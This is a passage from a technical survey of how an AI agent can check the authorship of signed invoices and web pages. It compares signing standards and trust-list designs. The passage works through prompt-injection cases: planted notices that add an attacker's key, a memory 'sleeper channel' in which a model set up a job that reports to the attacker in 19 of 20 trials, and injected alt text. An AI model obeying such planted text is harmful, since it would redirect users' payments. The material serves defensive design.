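| User or operator | Someone who deceives that person or can edit the trust list | The person enters the new key |
| First contact | Whoever supplies the first signed document | The new key looks like a stranger's |
| Author's domain | Whoever controls the website, its DNS records or a certificate for the domain | The verifier fetches the new key |
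| Certificate authority | Someone who deceives or breaks into an accepted authority | The authority certifies the new key |
| Login and public log | Whoever controls the account, the login provider or the certificate issuer | The login identity stays the same |

Unless a person enters the key, the verifier still needs to know which party to expect. Hardt and Meunier say that a verifier with no list of expected sites obtains only "an origin-bound pseudonym rather than an authorized identity". This verifier can tell which site a signature came from, but not whether the user has any reason to pay that site.

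### When the key sits beside the page

Suppose an intruder controls the server at northgate.example, which holds both the invoice and the key directory. The intruder changes the account number to 9920-5518, creates a new key pair, signs the altered invoice and puts the new public key in the directory. The verifier fetches the directory over HTTPS, finds the key and accepts the signature, so the signature check gives the user no more protection than HTTPS alone.

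A verifier that fetched the directory last week would reject the altered invoice because it still has Northgate's real key, but only until it next refreshes the directory. In Meunier and Major's design, a newer directory replaces an older one. This lets an honest owner change keys without contacting every verifier, but so can the intruder.

The signature does help when different parties control the page and the key. If a billing service hosts Northgate's invoices and Northgate publishes its keys on its own domain, an intruder at the billing service can alter invoices but can't sign them. Muscariello and colleagues make this separation a principle of their directory. The registry has to keep records available, but clients verify each record's integrity themselves by checking its hash, and decide by their own policy which publishers to accept. Someone who breaks into the registry therefore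 can't produce a publisher's signature.

Several proposals try to separate the key from the web server more thoroughly. Trust Over IP's *DID WebS Method Task Force* objects that did:web makes a document on the web server the only authority on an identifier's keys. *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) introduces the group's alternative, which adds to the web address a string cryptographically tied to the author's key. An intruder could delete the key document but could not link a different key to the same identifier. The user must still get the full identifier from a source the intruder doesn't control.

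The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Trust DID Web* gives did:web a history of key changes that software can verify. A draft submitted to the IETF (2025) divides the key information between the web server and the DNS server so that an attacker would have to change both, though this protects less if one administrator's password gives access to both.

### Changing keys and dealing with theft

To change keys, a Web Bot Auth operator publishes the new key alongside the old one, starts using it, and later removes the old one. Meunier and Major recommend that request signatures expire within 24 hours, so the old key soon becomes unnecessary. Invoices last longer: invoice 2041 is valid until 31 October, and if Northgate removed the old key on 1 October, the verifier would reject a genuine invoice for its last month. Northgate has to keep the old key in the directory until everything it signed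 with that key has expired, or sign those documents again with the new key.

A stolen key requires faster action, but Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke one. The operator can only remove the key from the directory, and each verifier keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets verifiers keep a copy for a day. If a verifier saved a copy at 9:00 on Monday and Northgate removed a stolen key at 10:00, that verifier could keep accepting invoices signed by the thief until 9:00 on Tuesday.

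Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only measure that takes effect sooner. Short lifetimes protect against someone who has captured an old signature, but a thief with the private key can make new signatures with new dates. The thief can also backdate an invoice, so Northgate can't limit the damage by declaring that everything it signed before the theft remains valid. The verifier would need independent evidence of the signing time, such as an entry in a public log.

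For payments, the verifier can fetch the directory again just before the money moves, but that fetch may fail. Meunier and Major treat a key as withdrawn if the directory loads without it, but not if the directory fails to load. They forbid verifiers to discard a saved key after a failed fetch, because otherwise one outage would revoke an operator's keys everywhere. But an attacker with a stolen key might block the fetch to keep that key in use. A website identifying bots can reasonably accept this risk. A payment system should probably hold payments once its copy of the directory is older than some limit, even though an outage at Northgate would then delay honest payments.

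Northgate could also keep its main key in protected hardware and use it only to authorise billing keys that expire after a few days. Hardt and Meunier describe this kind of delegation and treat the short lifetime as a substitute for revocation. This works only if Northgate creates a new billing key each time one expires, because renewing the authorisation for the same key would keep a stolen copy valid.

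### Systems that sign whatever their users submit

An attacker may not need to steal a key if a system will sign the attacker's text. Many publishing systems could sign every page automatically when a user presses "publish". If a document-sharing service signed every upload this way with a single key, anyone with an account could upload a false Northgate invoice and get a valid signature on it. The signature would show only that the file passed through the service.

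Unforgeability doesn't cover this case, because the owner's software did sign the message. Keeping the key in protected hardware doesn't help either, since the software can still use the hardware to sign. The same problem can arise inside Northgate. If an employee changes the account number in the billing database, the next invoice will contain the wrong number and the system will still sign it.

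The trust list should therefore record what a key's owner checks before signing. A service could sign a statement that includes the uploader's verified identity, and the verifier could then treat the uploader as the author. Northgate could use one key for pages that include customers' comments and another for payment details that an accountant has approved. Meunier and Major also advise against using one key for several purposes, though they are concerned with telling bots apart.

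### Why the rules must be in place at the task start

The *task start* is the moment before the agent reads any content that an attacker could have written. By then, someone must have settled the trust list's records of keys, required signatures and permitted writes. The argument for this has five steps:

1. The verifier's decision depends on these records as well as on the signature.
2. Anyone who can change the records can get a false value accepted without forging a signature.
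3. Once the model has read an attacker's text, that text may influence any decision the model makes.
4. If the model can then change the records, the attacker may be able to change them through the model.
5. The records must therefore stay fixed after the task start, or only a person or program that the text cannot influence may change them.

Suppose the agent opens invoice 2041 with an empty trust list and lets the model fill it in while reading. The attacker can add a notice that "Northgate Payments" now signs the company's invoices, with a link to a key. If the model accepts this, the attacker has chosen who counts as the author. Or the attacker can skip signing and write that the signing service is down for maintenance and that customers should pay unsigned invoices as usual. Someone with access to a key meant only for Northgate's blog can write that the key also covers payment details.

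An agent especially needs a rule for missing signatures before the task starts. Meunier and Major tell websites to conclude nothing from an unsigned request, since most requests have no signature. This is reasonable for a site that only wants to recognise its visitors, but a payment system has to refuse when it knows nothing about the author, unless someone decided otherwise beforehand. Muscariello and colleagues allow publishers to release an unsigned record when the public log is unavailable, and let each client set its own policy on whether to accept it. If an agent sets that policy only after it receives the record, the record's author can influence it.

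The system can meet the condition without knowing every key in advance. Ordinary code can apply a rule, fixed when the task starts, that accepts whatever keys Northgate's directory lists at the time of payment. The system also doesn't need a list of every website, because the write check can reject account numbers from unsigned content by default.

The records can safely change during a task if untrusted text has no influence on the change. In the split design described earlier, the privileged model never reads untrusted text, so it could safely add a supplier halfway through a task if the user asked, and the fifth step allows this. Fixing the records at the start is still the easiest way to meet the condition, because it is hard to show that what the model had read did not influence a later decision. Formal models of information flow put a similar condition on *endorsement*, the deliberate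 decision to raise the integrity label of data.

### A link to an author nobody listed

Suppose Northgate's signed account page has a note that Harrow Freight bills separately for delivery, with a link to an €85 bill at harrow.example. Harrow has signed the bill with a key listed in its own directory. The verifier can establish that whoever controls harrow.example signed the bill, but Harrow is not on the trust list.

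The agent should not accept Harrow just because Northgate linked to it. The user trusted Northgate to state what it charges, not to choose other companies for the user to pay. If a link were enough, Harrow could link to another company, and that company to a third, until the list included firms that neither the user nor Northgate knew anything about. The link might also be in a customer's comment that Northgate's system signed automatically.

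The agent can stop and report that it can't verify the payee. This is safe, but the user has to finish the job by hand. In the ROPE tests, many of the failed tasks were refusals like this.

Asking the user keeps the task going, provided that the attacker can't manipulate the answer or reuse it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, specify a suitable form of approval. The system computes a hash of the exact action:

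δ = H(kind of action, inputs, arguments, target, owner's device)

The approval contains δ, an expiry time and a single-use number. It arrives through a separate hardware-protected device that the model cannot write to. An approval to pay Harrow €85 therefore can't authorise a different payment, or the same payment twice. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may still misread a long description or approve a harmful action that looks harmless.

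Asking the user whether they expected a bill from harrow.example is more useful than asking them to check Harrow's account number. They can't judge the number, but they may well know whether Northgate uses an outside delivery firm. The verifier has to supply the domain name itself, because a name the model copied from the page might be false.

The agent can also continue without a question if Northgate signs a delegation, such as a statement that Harrow's key may sign delivery bills of up to €200 until 31 December. This works only if the trust list already allows Northgate to appoint other payees. Otherwise, a page read during the task would be extending its author's authority. Harrow's authority is then whatever both documents allow:

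scope(Harrow) = what Northgate may delegate ∩ what Northgate's statement grants

An ordinary link does not express delegation, and neither does a second signature over someone else's text. Meunier and Major state that signing a request that already carries another party's signature does not amount to delegation or consent. Delegation also weakens security, because anyone who steals Northgate's key can appoint their own payee. The trust list should therefore limit payment amounts and forbid Harrow to delegate further.

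### Memory from an earlier session

Some agents run permanently and keep notes between sessions, so a new task may begin with an attacker's text already in memory. Maloyan and Namiot call this a *sleeper channel* and trace an example through the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An attacker emails a tip about a daily "health-check", including a web address the attacker controls. The agent summarises the email in a note. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health-check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw allows only the owner to schedule jobs, but this rule doesn't stop the attack because the owner made the request.

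Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed advanced model this note and request, along with OpenClaw's standard security warning and the markers it puts around outside text. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created the job with the attacker's address. A two-stage version of the attack succeeded in 7 of 10. This was a small test of one model, and the owner had specifically asked for the job in the email, but it shows that a text warning to the model was not enough in that situation.

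The same thing could happen to a trust list. In September, the agent reads an unsigned email from an attacker announcing that Northgate has a new signing key, and saves this in its notes. In October, it builds its trust list from those notes and includes the attacker's key. Although the agent builds the list before opening any invoices, the attacker's text has already reached the model.

The remedy is for memory to keep the origin of everything in it. Maloyan and Namiot have ordinary code attach a source tag to each item as it arrives. If the agent makes a new item from items *b*₁ to *bₙ*, its provenance Π includes every source behind them:

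Π(new item) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(*bᵢ*) ∪ Π(*bᵢ*))

Here τ is an item's own source tag. Summarising an email therefore can't remove its sender from the summary's sources. A write may proceed only if all its sources are on the owner's trust list or the owner approves that exact write. For invoices, the memory should also keep the signed statement so the verifier can recheck its expiry date and sequence number. The trust list should be stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

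This defence could require many approvals. Maloyan and Namiot count everything the model has seen in the current session as a possible source of a write. After the model reads one unsigned email from a stranger, every later payment or message in that session would need approval, even if it was unrelated to the email. They have not measured how much work an agent could still do, or how well the defence resists attackers who adapt to it. They offer a proof that the rule holds under seven conditions, one of which is that every read and write passes through the tracking code. Their adapter for OpenClaw covers five of the ten points where that code has to run.

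### How narrow trust should be

In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the owner trusts a particular person on a particular device. Trusting everything that arrives by email or from a particular website could save effort, but they reject trusting a whole channel as "too coarse", because even contacts whom the owner has allowed to message the agent may be untrustworthy. The owner needs to make similar distinctions within a website, since northgate.example might hold invoices, a public forum and advertisements.

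Trust also has to depend on the action. Suppose a signed invoice from Northgate tells customers to reset their account password to one printed on the page. The signature is valid, perhaps because an intruder added the text to the billing system before the system signed the invoice. The user trusted Northgate to state what it charges, which gives the agent no reason to change a password. Maloyan and Namiot's basic rule would not make this distinction, because it lets content from any source in the trusted set influence any kind of write. They also limit what each installed skill may do, but these limits apply to the skill, not to the author of the text it handles.

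A trust list for Northgate could be narrower:

| Resource | Signature required | What its content may set |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Billing key | Amount of an invoice the user named, up to €5,000 |
| Payment details page | Finance key | Northgate's account number |
| Help pages and forum | None | Nothing used in a write |

This version moves the account number from the invoice to a separate page, because amounts change with every order and account numbers rarely do. An accountant could keep the finance key offline and use it perhaps once a year. Someone who stole the billing key could then overcharge the customer up to the limit, but couldn't send the money to a new account. If one key signed everything, the thief could redirect every payment.

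Narrow rules take effort to write, and a missing rule makes the agent refuse legitimate work. Few users would write them for each supplier. An operator could provide a standard set, leaving the user to enter only the company's domain and a spending limit. Some suppliers, such as a company that prints a different account number on every invoice, would still need their own rules before the agent could pay them.

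## Standards and proposals for signing web pages and documents

Northgate could write its own software to sign invoices, but every customer's verifier would need matching software. A shared standard would avoid this. Several of the specifications below cover large parts of the check, but none covers all of it. How much each would help an agent depends on which bytes the signature covers, whether it covers the URL, whose key makes the signature, and who has deployed the specification.

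### Early proposals

In *The Semantic Web* (2001), Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila imagined a web on which software agents would read data and act on it for their users. They expected agents to check digital signatures before relying on the data. In one of their examples, an accounting program receives a statement that its owner owes money to an online shop and has to make sure that nobody forged it. Few publishers ever signed their data this way.

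In *cryptographically signed web-content*, Bendtsen (2004) proposed a way to sign ordinary web pages. That summer, attackers had broken into a number of web servers and added a malicious script to every page. Under the proposal, the page's author signs the whole file, preferably on a computer other than the web server, and stores the signature in a second file. Tags at the top of the page give the addresses of the signature and the certificate, and the reader's software checks that the certificate names the right server. An intruder who controls only the server then can't alter the page without being detected.

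The signature does not tie the page to its URL. Bendtsen dismissed replay because "it does not matter if data are sent again". This may be true of a news article, but the fired bookkeeper in the earlier example could resend an old invoice to redirect a payment. Bendtsen also accepted that the method can't stop an attacker from removing the signature. The draft expired in 2005 without becoming a standard.

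A single signature for a whole page is awkward when the page has several authors. A blog page, for example, may combine the blogger's post, the host's menus, advertisements and readers' comments. *Securing Web Content* (Koskela, Weaver and colleagues, 2009) proposes a separate signature for each block and presents a Firefox plug-in that checks them. The author's browser signs named fields, such as a heading and a message. The reader's plug-in checks the signature and then inserts the fields into the page, so the site can change its design without invalidating the signature. This would suit an agent, which needs the named fields more than the layout.

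In their system, each author creates a key, and the plug-in builds trust from its record of earlier encounters. A site can name the keys of partners, such as advertisers. On a page that names them, the prototype gives partners the same privileges as the site itself, unless the user already distrusts them. A payment agent should not copy this rule, as the Harrow Freight example showed.

### HTTP Message Signatures

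A web server's response consists of the content and header fields that describe it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), which the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, defines a way to sign chosen parts of a response or request.

A signature over the raw bytes of a whole message would often fail, because machines that relay web traffic may reorder or combine header fields. The signer instead picks the parts that matter, writes each one in a standard form on its own line, and signs those lines. The signer can't include the content directly, so it has to put a hash of the content in a header field and sign that field.

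Servers often compress a page before sending it, so a hash of the compressed bytes won't match the file that the customer saves. The IETF slides *Unencoded Digest* (2025) show one short response that carries two different hashes, one for the compressed version and one for the uncompressed version. *HTTP Unencoded Digest* (Pardue and West, 2026) defines a header field for the hash of the uncompressed content. By August 2026, the IETF had approved this specification, which was awaiting publication.

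With these two specifications, Northgate could send invoice 2041 like this (with long lines broken and the hash and signature shortened):

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Unencoded-Digest: sha-256=:fB4…QKk=:
Signature-Input: bill=("unencoded-digest";sf "content-type"
    "@target-uri";req);created=1788220800;
    expires=1793404800;keyid="northgate-billing-2"
Signature: bill=:Tm9…Zw==:

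{"invoice": 2041, "amount_eur": 1840, "account": "4471-0093"}
```

| Part of the response | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unencoded-Digest | Gives the SHA-256 hash of the uncompressed invoice |
| "unencoded-digest";sf | Puts that hash under the signature, and through it every byte of the invoice |
| "content-type" | Puts the file format under the signature |
| "@target-uri";req | Puts the URL of the agent's request under the signature |
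| created, expires | Give 1 September and 31 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| keyid | Names the key, which the verifier looks up in the trust list |
| Signature | Holds the signature; the label "bill" connects it to the list of covered parts |

To check the signature, the verifier first writes out the lines that Northgate should have signed:

```
"unencoded-digest";sf: sha-256=:fB4…QKk=:
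"content-type": application/json
"@target-uri";req: https://northgate.example/invoices/2041
"@signature-params": (the covered parts, dates and key name, as above)
```

The response doesn't contain the URL. The verifier takes it from its own request, as in the general design, so a server that returns invoice 1987 at this address can't pass the check. Because the URL is the same for every request, Northgate can sign in advance and keep its key off the web server. The verifier must still hash the content and compare the result with the signed hash.

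RFC 9421 has no sequence number, but the signature's creation time can serve the same purpose. It has the same limit for a verifier that has never seen the invoice.

The signer chooses which parts of a message to sign, so the verifier must check that the signature covers the parts it needs. Suppose Northgate uses the same key for another service and signs only the content type of its responses. An attacker could copy one of those signatures onto a false invoice of the same type, and the signature would be valid. Backman and colleagues therefore require each application of the standard to define which parts a signature must cover and how the verifier gets its keys. In one of their examples, the server signs the host and path of the request but leaves out the query string because it doesn't affect the response. For an address like northgate.example/invoice?id=2041, the same choice would let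 an attacker answer a request for one invoice with the signed response for another.

Signing the URL also creates practical problems. Many sites have a gateway that rewrites the address of each request before passing it on. The server behind the gateway needs the original address, or it will sign one that the agent never requested. When a browser saves an invoice, it normally keeps the content but not the header fields, so the signature is lost unless the agent's software stores those fields too.

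RFC 9421 is a finished standard that provides tools for signing HTTP messages, but websites don't necessarily use it to sign their pages. Web Bot Auth, the bot identification system described earlier, uses it to sign the agent's request. The website can then identify the agent's operator, but the agent learns nothing about who wrote the page.

### Signature-based Integrity in Chrome

Web pages often load scripts from other companies' servers. With an older feature called Subresource Integrity, a page can include the hash of the script it expects, and the browser refuses any other file. But the hash stops matching whenever the script's owner publishes an update, so every page that includes it has to change at the same moment.

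WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a draft from a community group that develops early web proposals, replaces the hash with a public key. The owner can then update the script and sign each new version. The browser takes three steps before running the script:

1. It checks the signature in the response's header fields, using the public key given there.
2. It checks that the page asked for this same key.
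3. It hashes the script and compares the result with the signed hash.

The second step makes the signature useful. An attacker can sign a malicious script with a new key, but the page doesn't list that key. The page's author chose which keys to list before the browser fetched the script, just as the agent's trust list has to exist before the task starts.

Chrome shipped this feature in version 141, according to its release notes. In August 2025, Mike West of Google, who edits the draft, had used Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) to ask for permission to release it, and three reviewers approved within a week. WebDX's *Signature-based resource integrity*, which tracks browser support, gives release dates of 30 September 2025 for Chrome and 3 October for Microsoft's Edge, and lists no support in Firefox or Safari. Apple's browser team supported the idea, while Mozilla had not taken a position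 when Google asked to ship it.

The feature applies to scripts and stylesheets that a page loads, so if an agent uses Chrome to open an invoice, the browser doesn't look for a signature on the invoice itself. The feature can still block one way of showing the agent a false account number. If Northgate's page loads a library from a file host and names the library author's key, an intruder at the host can't alter the library to display a different number. The feature doesn't protect the agent if the library's author is the attacker.

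The required signature covers only the hash, not the URL. The draft acknowledges that an attacker could therefore replace one of a company's signed scripts with another, and recommends a separate key for each library. This gap held up the proposal at W3C, the main standards body for the web. W3C TAG's *Signature-Based Integrity* (2025) records a review by W3C's architecture group, in which Martin Thomson called such substitution a core attack and asked whether the signature must cover the URL.

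West replied that this would make the feature fragile, because the system that signs a script would have to know the address where it will later be served. Redirects are another problem, since the browser might have to check a signature at each step. Another possibility was to sign a random value that the page also contains, but then the page and the script would have to change together, which the feature was meant to avoid. Thomson (2025) announced in February that the group was postponing its review until West had worked through these questions. In August, West reported that separate keys had been enough for the developers who tried the feature.

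Separate keys may well be enough for a company with five script libraries. But Northgate would need a separate key for every invoice, and each customer would have to learn the right key before opening the invoice. Signing the URL is easier, and Northgate's billing software already knows the URL where it will publish each invoice.

### Binding a response to its URL

*Signed HTTP Exchanges*, a draft by Yasskin, lets a website sign a response so that another server can deliver it. The signature covers the requested URL, the response's header fields and a hash of the content. The browser checks the signature against a certificate for the original site. If Northgate signed an invoice this way, a search engine could deliver a copy, and the browser would still treat it as a page from northgate.example.

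This is close to what an agent needs, because the site signs with its own key and the signature covers the page's address. Signatures last at most seven days, which limits the replay of old versions, but an invoice valid from 1 September to 31 October would need nine consecutive signatures. The site also needs a special kind of certificate.

Google added signed exchanges to Chrome in 2019, mainly so that its search pages could preload results without revealing the user's interest to each site. Mozilla classified the proposal as harmful. Part of the dispute was over whether a browser should show one site's address when another company delivers the page. An agent could verify the signature without displaying an address, so it could use signed exchanges without resolving that dispute. However, few sites had a reason to produce them for anyone except Google.

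Trusted Shops, a company that certifies online shops, has a more recent protocol designed for agents, which lets them request signed information about how trustworthy a site is. The response includes the address the agent asked about, and the signature covers it. Without the address, a phishing page could present a genuine response that the attacker had obtained for a different page on the same site.

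The agent checks the signature, expiry date and URL much as in the general design. Trusted Shops also tells agents to reject a response if its key is still missing after they download the key list again.

The signed address leaves out the query string because a full URL may contain session numbers and tracking codes that differ for every visitor. The shortened address is enough to identify a shop's rating, but it can't distinguish invoices whose URLs differ only in the query string. The key belongs to the rating company, so the response is evidence about a shop's reputation, not about the account number on its invoice.

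### Manifests and public logs

Someone who controls a web server can send altered code to one user and the normal code to everyone else. This is a serious problem for encrypted messaging on the web, because the site supplies the program that is supposed to keep messages secret from it. Rosenberg's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* describes a proposed remedy called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT).

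A participating site publishes a *manifest*, a list that pairs the hash of each file with its path. The manifest also lists the file types the browser must check. A site can list some files, such as error pages, without a path, which allows them to appear at any address.

The site's successive manifests go into a public log. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of the *i*th manifest, the log computes a running hash:

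*c*₁ = H(*m*₁), *c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

Changing an old manifest would change every running hash after it. An independent organisation called a *witness* remembers the last value it saw, checks that the new log only adds to the old one, and signs the result. A central service combines the logs of many sites into one tree, and the witnesses sign the top of the tree so that they don't have to follow each site separately. The browser then checks the witnesses' signatures, confirms that the manifest is the newest in the site's log, and compares each file with the manifest.

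Suppose an intruder at northgate.example changes a script so that it displays account 9920-5518. The browser refuses the script unless the intruder logs a new manifest. If the intruder does so, the browser accepts the script, because the witnesses confirm only that the log is intact, not who wrote the script. Rosenberg acknowledges that the log, like Sigstore's, records such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

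WEBCAT, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, adds the missing information about authorship. The site lists the developers who must sign its manifest, identifying them by their logins with Sigstore, the signing service described earlier. A browser plug-in checks their signatures. Rosenberg explains how WAICT's manifests could carry the same list.

An intruder could respond by deleting the list of developers or withdrawing the site from the scheme, a form of signature stripping. Under WAICT, browsers come with a list of participating sites, so they can detect when a manifest is missing. They also enforce a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before accepting a change. If an intruder replaces the developers' names at 10:00 on Monday, browsers reject the new names until 10:00 on Tuesday, which gives the site's owner a day to notice. An agent's trust list could apply the same delay to a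 change of payment key, which would harm few honest suppliers.

Old versions are a problem here too. If witnesses' signatures were valid for ten years, a site could deliver any version from the last ten years. Rosenberg suggests a validity of about a week, so every site would have to fetch new signatures weekly even if nothing had changed.

WAICT is designed for programs, not for the data they display. It targets scripts and compiled code first, and images later. Even if the format allowed invoices, WAICT would suit them poorly, because it relies on a storage service that makes every logged file available to auditors, and Northgate's customers would not want their bills there. It would work better for a public help page or a page of payment details.

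*Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, a 2026 conference talk by Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, traces the approach to Code Verify, a browser extension that Meta released in 2022. The extension compares the code of WhatsApp's website with a manifest, and compares the manifest's hash with a copy held by the internet company Cloudflare. WEBCAT followed in 2025. WAICT is at an earlier stage. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* announces a prototype that users have to switch on in the test version of Firefox, and describes it as unfinished.

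### Signing a section of a page

HTMLTrust returns to the 2009 idea of signing one part of a page. Grey's *System Architecture* describes a new page element, signed-section, that encloses an article or paragraph. The element contains the text, some details about the author, a hash, a signature and a did:web identifier for the author's key. A browser extension checks the signature and displays the result.

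Publishing software often changes spacing or replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones. To keep such changes from breaking the signature, HTMLTrust canonicalises the text before hashing it. It merges all kinds of spaces, turns different dashes into a plain hyphen, and removes invisible characters. An attacker can make any change that these rules erase without being detected, so the rules must erase only differences that don't matter.

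The project's own review found some that do. In a task list for the tool that signs pages built with Hugo, a website generator, jt55401, in *Align Hugo signer with canonical protocol decisions*, asks for the signature to cover several attributes of the page's elements. An attribute is a setting inside an element's tag, which readers usually don't see. Each one in the list offers an attacker something different:

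| Attribute | What it contains | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|---|
| href | The address a link leads to | Keep the signed words "Pay invoice 2041" and send the agent to another site |
| src | The address of an image | Replace a picture that shows the account number or a payment code |
| alt | A text description of an image | Add a false account number or an injected instruction |
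| aria-label | A label for screen readers | Rename a button for any agent that reads labels instead of pixels |

The last two matter more for agents than for most people. A sighted visitor rarely sees an image's description, but an agent that reads the page's code may treat it like any other text, so a signature that covers everything a person sees can still leave out text that an agent acts on.

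According to the same list, the tool should bind signatures to a full *origin* (the protocol, host and port number, as in https://northgate.example:443) instead of a host name. Different people may run services on different ports of one machine, and a signature tied only to northgate.example would be valid on all of them. Even a full origin does not include the path. In HTMLTrust's instructions for the Hugo tool, the publisher supplies a domain, not the address of each page. An attacker could therefore move a signed section from /invoices/1987 to /invoices/2041, unless the signed text includes the invoice number and the verifier compares it with the user's request.

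Removing invisible characters has a less obvious risk, because some of them control whether text runs from left to right or right to left. An attacker could put one in front of 4471-0093 so that a browser draws 3900-1744. The canonical text would not change, so the signature would still be valid. The attacker can only rearrange digits that are already there, but an agent would still get the wrong number from a screenshot and would need to read the canonical text to get the right one.

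Scripts can also change a signed section after the page has loaded, for example by adding a "copy" button, and the check then fails even though nobody has tampered with the page. HTMLTrust's notes suggest moving such additions outside the section or checking a fresh copy of the page that no script has changed. They also propose a marker for parts that the hash should ignore. The marker is safe only if the agent ignores those parts too. Otherwise, an attacker could add a false account number inside the signed section and mark it to be ignored, and the signature would still match.

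Grey's design also computes a SimHash, a hash that changes only a little when the text changes a little, so it can help people find edited copies of an article. A verifier must not accept a close match as proof that the text is unaltered, since changing one digit of an account number may leave the SimHash almost the same.

HTMLTrust is, by its own description, an early-stage project. It has a published specification, a Chrome extension and a WordPress plug-in, but no formal proposal to the W3C and no standard for its canonical form. Dillo, a small independent browser, has a simpler proposal that resembles Bendtsen's. The author signs the HTML file as it stands, and a link at the top of the page leads to the signature. This avoids every problem with canonical forms, but any server that reformats the page will break the signature.

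### C2PA manifests for media and documents

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has the most widely used scheme for signed media files. A C2PA manifest, unlike a WAICT one, is a record attached to a single file. It contains statements about the file's origin and editing, such as the camera model or the use of an AI image generator. It also includes a hash of the file's bytes, excluding those of the manifest itself, and a signature covers the whole record. Leica, Adobe, Google and OpenAI have built the scheme into products.

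C2PA does not tie a file to a URL. This makes sense for a news photograph, which many sites may publish, but it also lets an attacker put a genuine invoice at the wrong address. A publisher could add the address to the manifest, but this would help only if the agent's verifier checked for it and rejected files without it.

The signing key usually belongs to the company whose device or program made the file. If Northgate's bookkeeper exports an invoice from a signing program, the signature may show which program produced the PDF but not which business issued it. An attacker could use the same program to create a false invoice with a valid signature. To prevent this, the trust list would have to require a certificate in Northgate's own name.

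C2PA manifests can be embedded in PDF files, so the format could serve for invoices and contracts. Plain text has no natural place for a manifest, so C2PA encodes it as invisible Unicode characters that are copied along with the words. But many programs delete such characters. HTMLTrust's canonicalisation removes the kind that C2PA uses, so text that passed through it would lose its manifest. An ordinary cleaning step could therefore remove a signature without an attacker's involvement, and an agent that treats a missing signature as harmless could be fooled.

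### Signatures by someone other than the author

Most pages have no author's signature, and an agent can't make their authors add one. Other parties can still sign a record of what they received, which is useful evidence of a page's content but doesn't establish who wrote it.

*WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) defines signatures for web archives, which are files that store copies of pages as a browser received them. The archive contains a list of hashes for all its files, and the archiver signs the hash of that list. The archive records each page with its URL, so the signature covers the address too. In the simpler version, the archive includes only a public key, and a reader has to find out elsewhere whose key it is. In the stronger version, the archiver uses a certificate for a domain and gets a signed timestamp from an independent service. The archiver's claimed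 time must be within ten minutes of that timestamp.

Kreymer and colleagues make clear that readers have to trust the archiver, since HTTPS gives the archiver no proof of what the server sent. A dishonest archiver could invent the whole page, and even an honest archive of a hacked page would contain the attacker's account number under a valid signature. An agent could still use a trusted archive to check for changes. If last month's copy of Northgate's payment details page has a different account number from today's, the agent has a reason to stop and ask.

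*Web Proofs* reduce the need to trust the person who made the copy. In TLSNotary, one such system, the user's software connects to an ordinary website with the help of a second party, the notary. The software and the notary each hold only a share of the secret keys that HTTPS uses to protect the server's response. The software therefore can't make up a response. It must commit to the encrypted data it received before it gets what it needs to read and prove the contents. The notary signs a record of the session without seeing the page. The user can later reveal part of the page, such as the account number, and keep the rest private.

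The website's operator doesn't have to cooperate or know about this. The result gives a third party evidence that a particular server sent particular data. A finance department could use it to check what an agent saw before paying an invoice. But the user and the notary could produce a false proof if they worked together, and the proof doesn't show who wrote the data. If an intruder had changed the invoice on Northgate's server, the agent could still prove that the server sent it, even though the account number was wrong.

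### Comparison

The following table applies the four questions to each specification. For deployment, it gives the most recent status known by October 2026.

| Specification | What the signature covers | URL covered? | Whose key? | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) | Chosen parts of a message; the content through a hash | If the signer includes it | Any key the application accepts | Finished standard; other systems build on it |
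| Signature-based Integrity | Hash of a script or stylesheet | Not required | Script's owner; the page names the key | Chrome and Edge since autumn 2025 |
| Signed HTTP Exchanges | URL, header fields and content | Yes | Website, through a special certificate | Added to Chrome in 2019; opposed by Mozilla |
| Trusted Shops protocol | Information about a site's trustworthiness | Yes, without the query string | The rating company | One company's protocol |
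| WAICT | Top of a tree that leads to each site's list of file hashes | Domain, and the path for most files | Witnesses, who don't vouch for the author | Prototype in Firefox's test version |
| WEBCAT | A site's list of file hashes | Through the list | The site's developers | Browser plug-in since 2025 |
| HTMLTrust | Standard form of a section's text, with details about the author | Domain only | Section's author | Early tools for Chrome, WordPress and Hugo |
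| C2PA | A file's bytes and statements about its history | No | Usually the maker of the device or program | Cameras, phones, editing programs and image generators |
| Signed web archives (WACZ) | Hashes of all files in the archive | Yes, as the archiver recorded it | Archiver | Archiving tools |
| Web Proofs | Record of a session with a server | Yes, if the user reveals the request | Notary | Specialist tools such as TLSNotary |
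| Web Bot Auth | The agent's request, not the page | Site's host name | Agent's operator | Draft standard for identifying bots |

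## What formal models prove about signed data inside an agent

Once the verifier accepts an invoice, the agent may copy the account number into a payment form, add two amounts, or save a summary for next month. Northgate's signature covers none of these results, because Northgate never saw them. The code that checks a payment therefore needs a separate record of where each value came from. Several formal models describe how to keep such a record and what it guarantees.

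### How labels follow data

Integrity labels mark whether data may influence a write. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and any value computed from both kinds of data is untrusted. Suppose the agent adds the €1,840 on Northgate's signed invoice to an €85 delivery charge from an unsigned page. The total of €1,925 is untrusted, because whoever wrote the unsigned page could have made it almost any number. In symbols:

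ℓ(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = ℓ(*a*) ⊔ ℓ(*b*)

Here ℓ(*a*) is the label of *a*, *f* is any computation, and ⊔ selects the less trusted of two labels.

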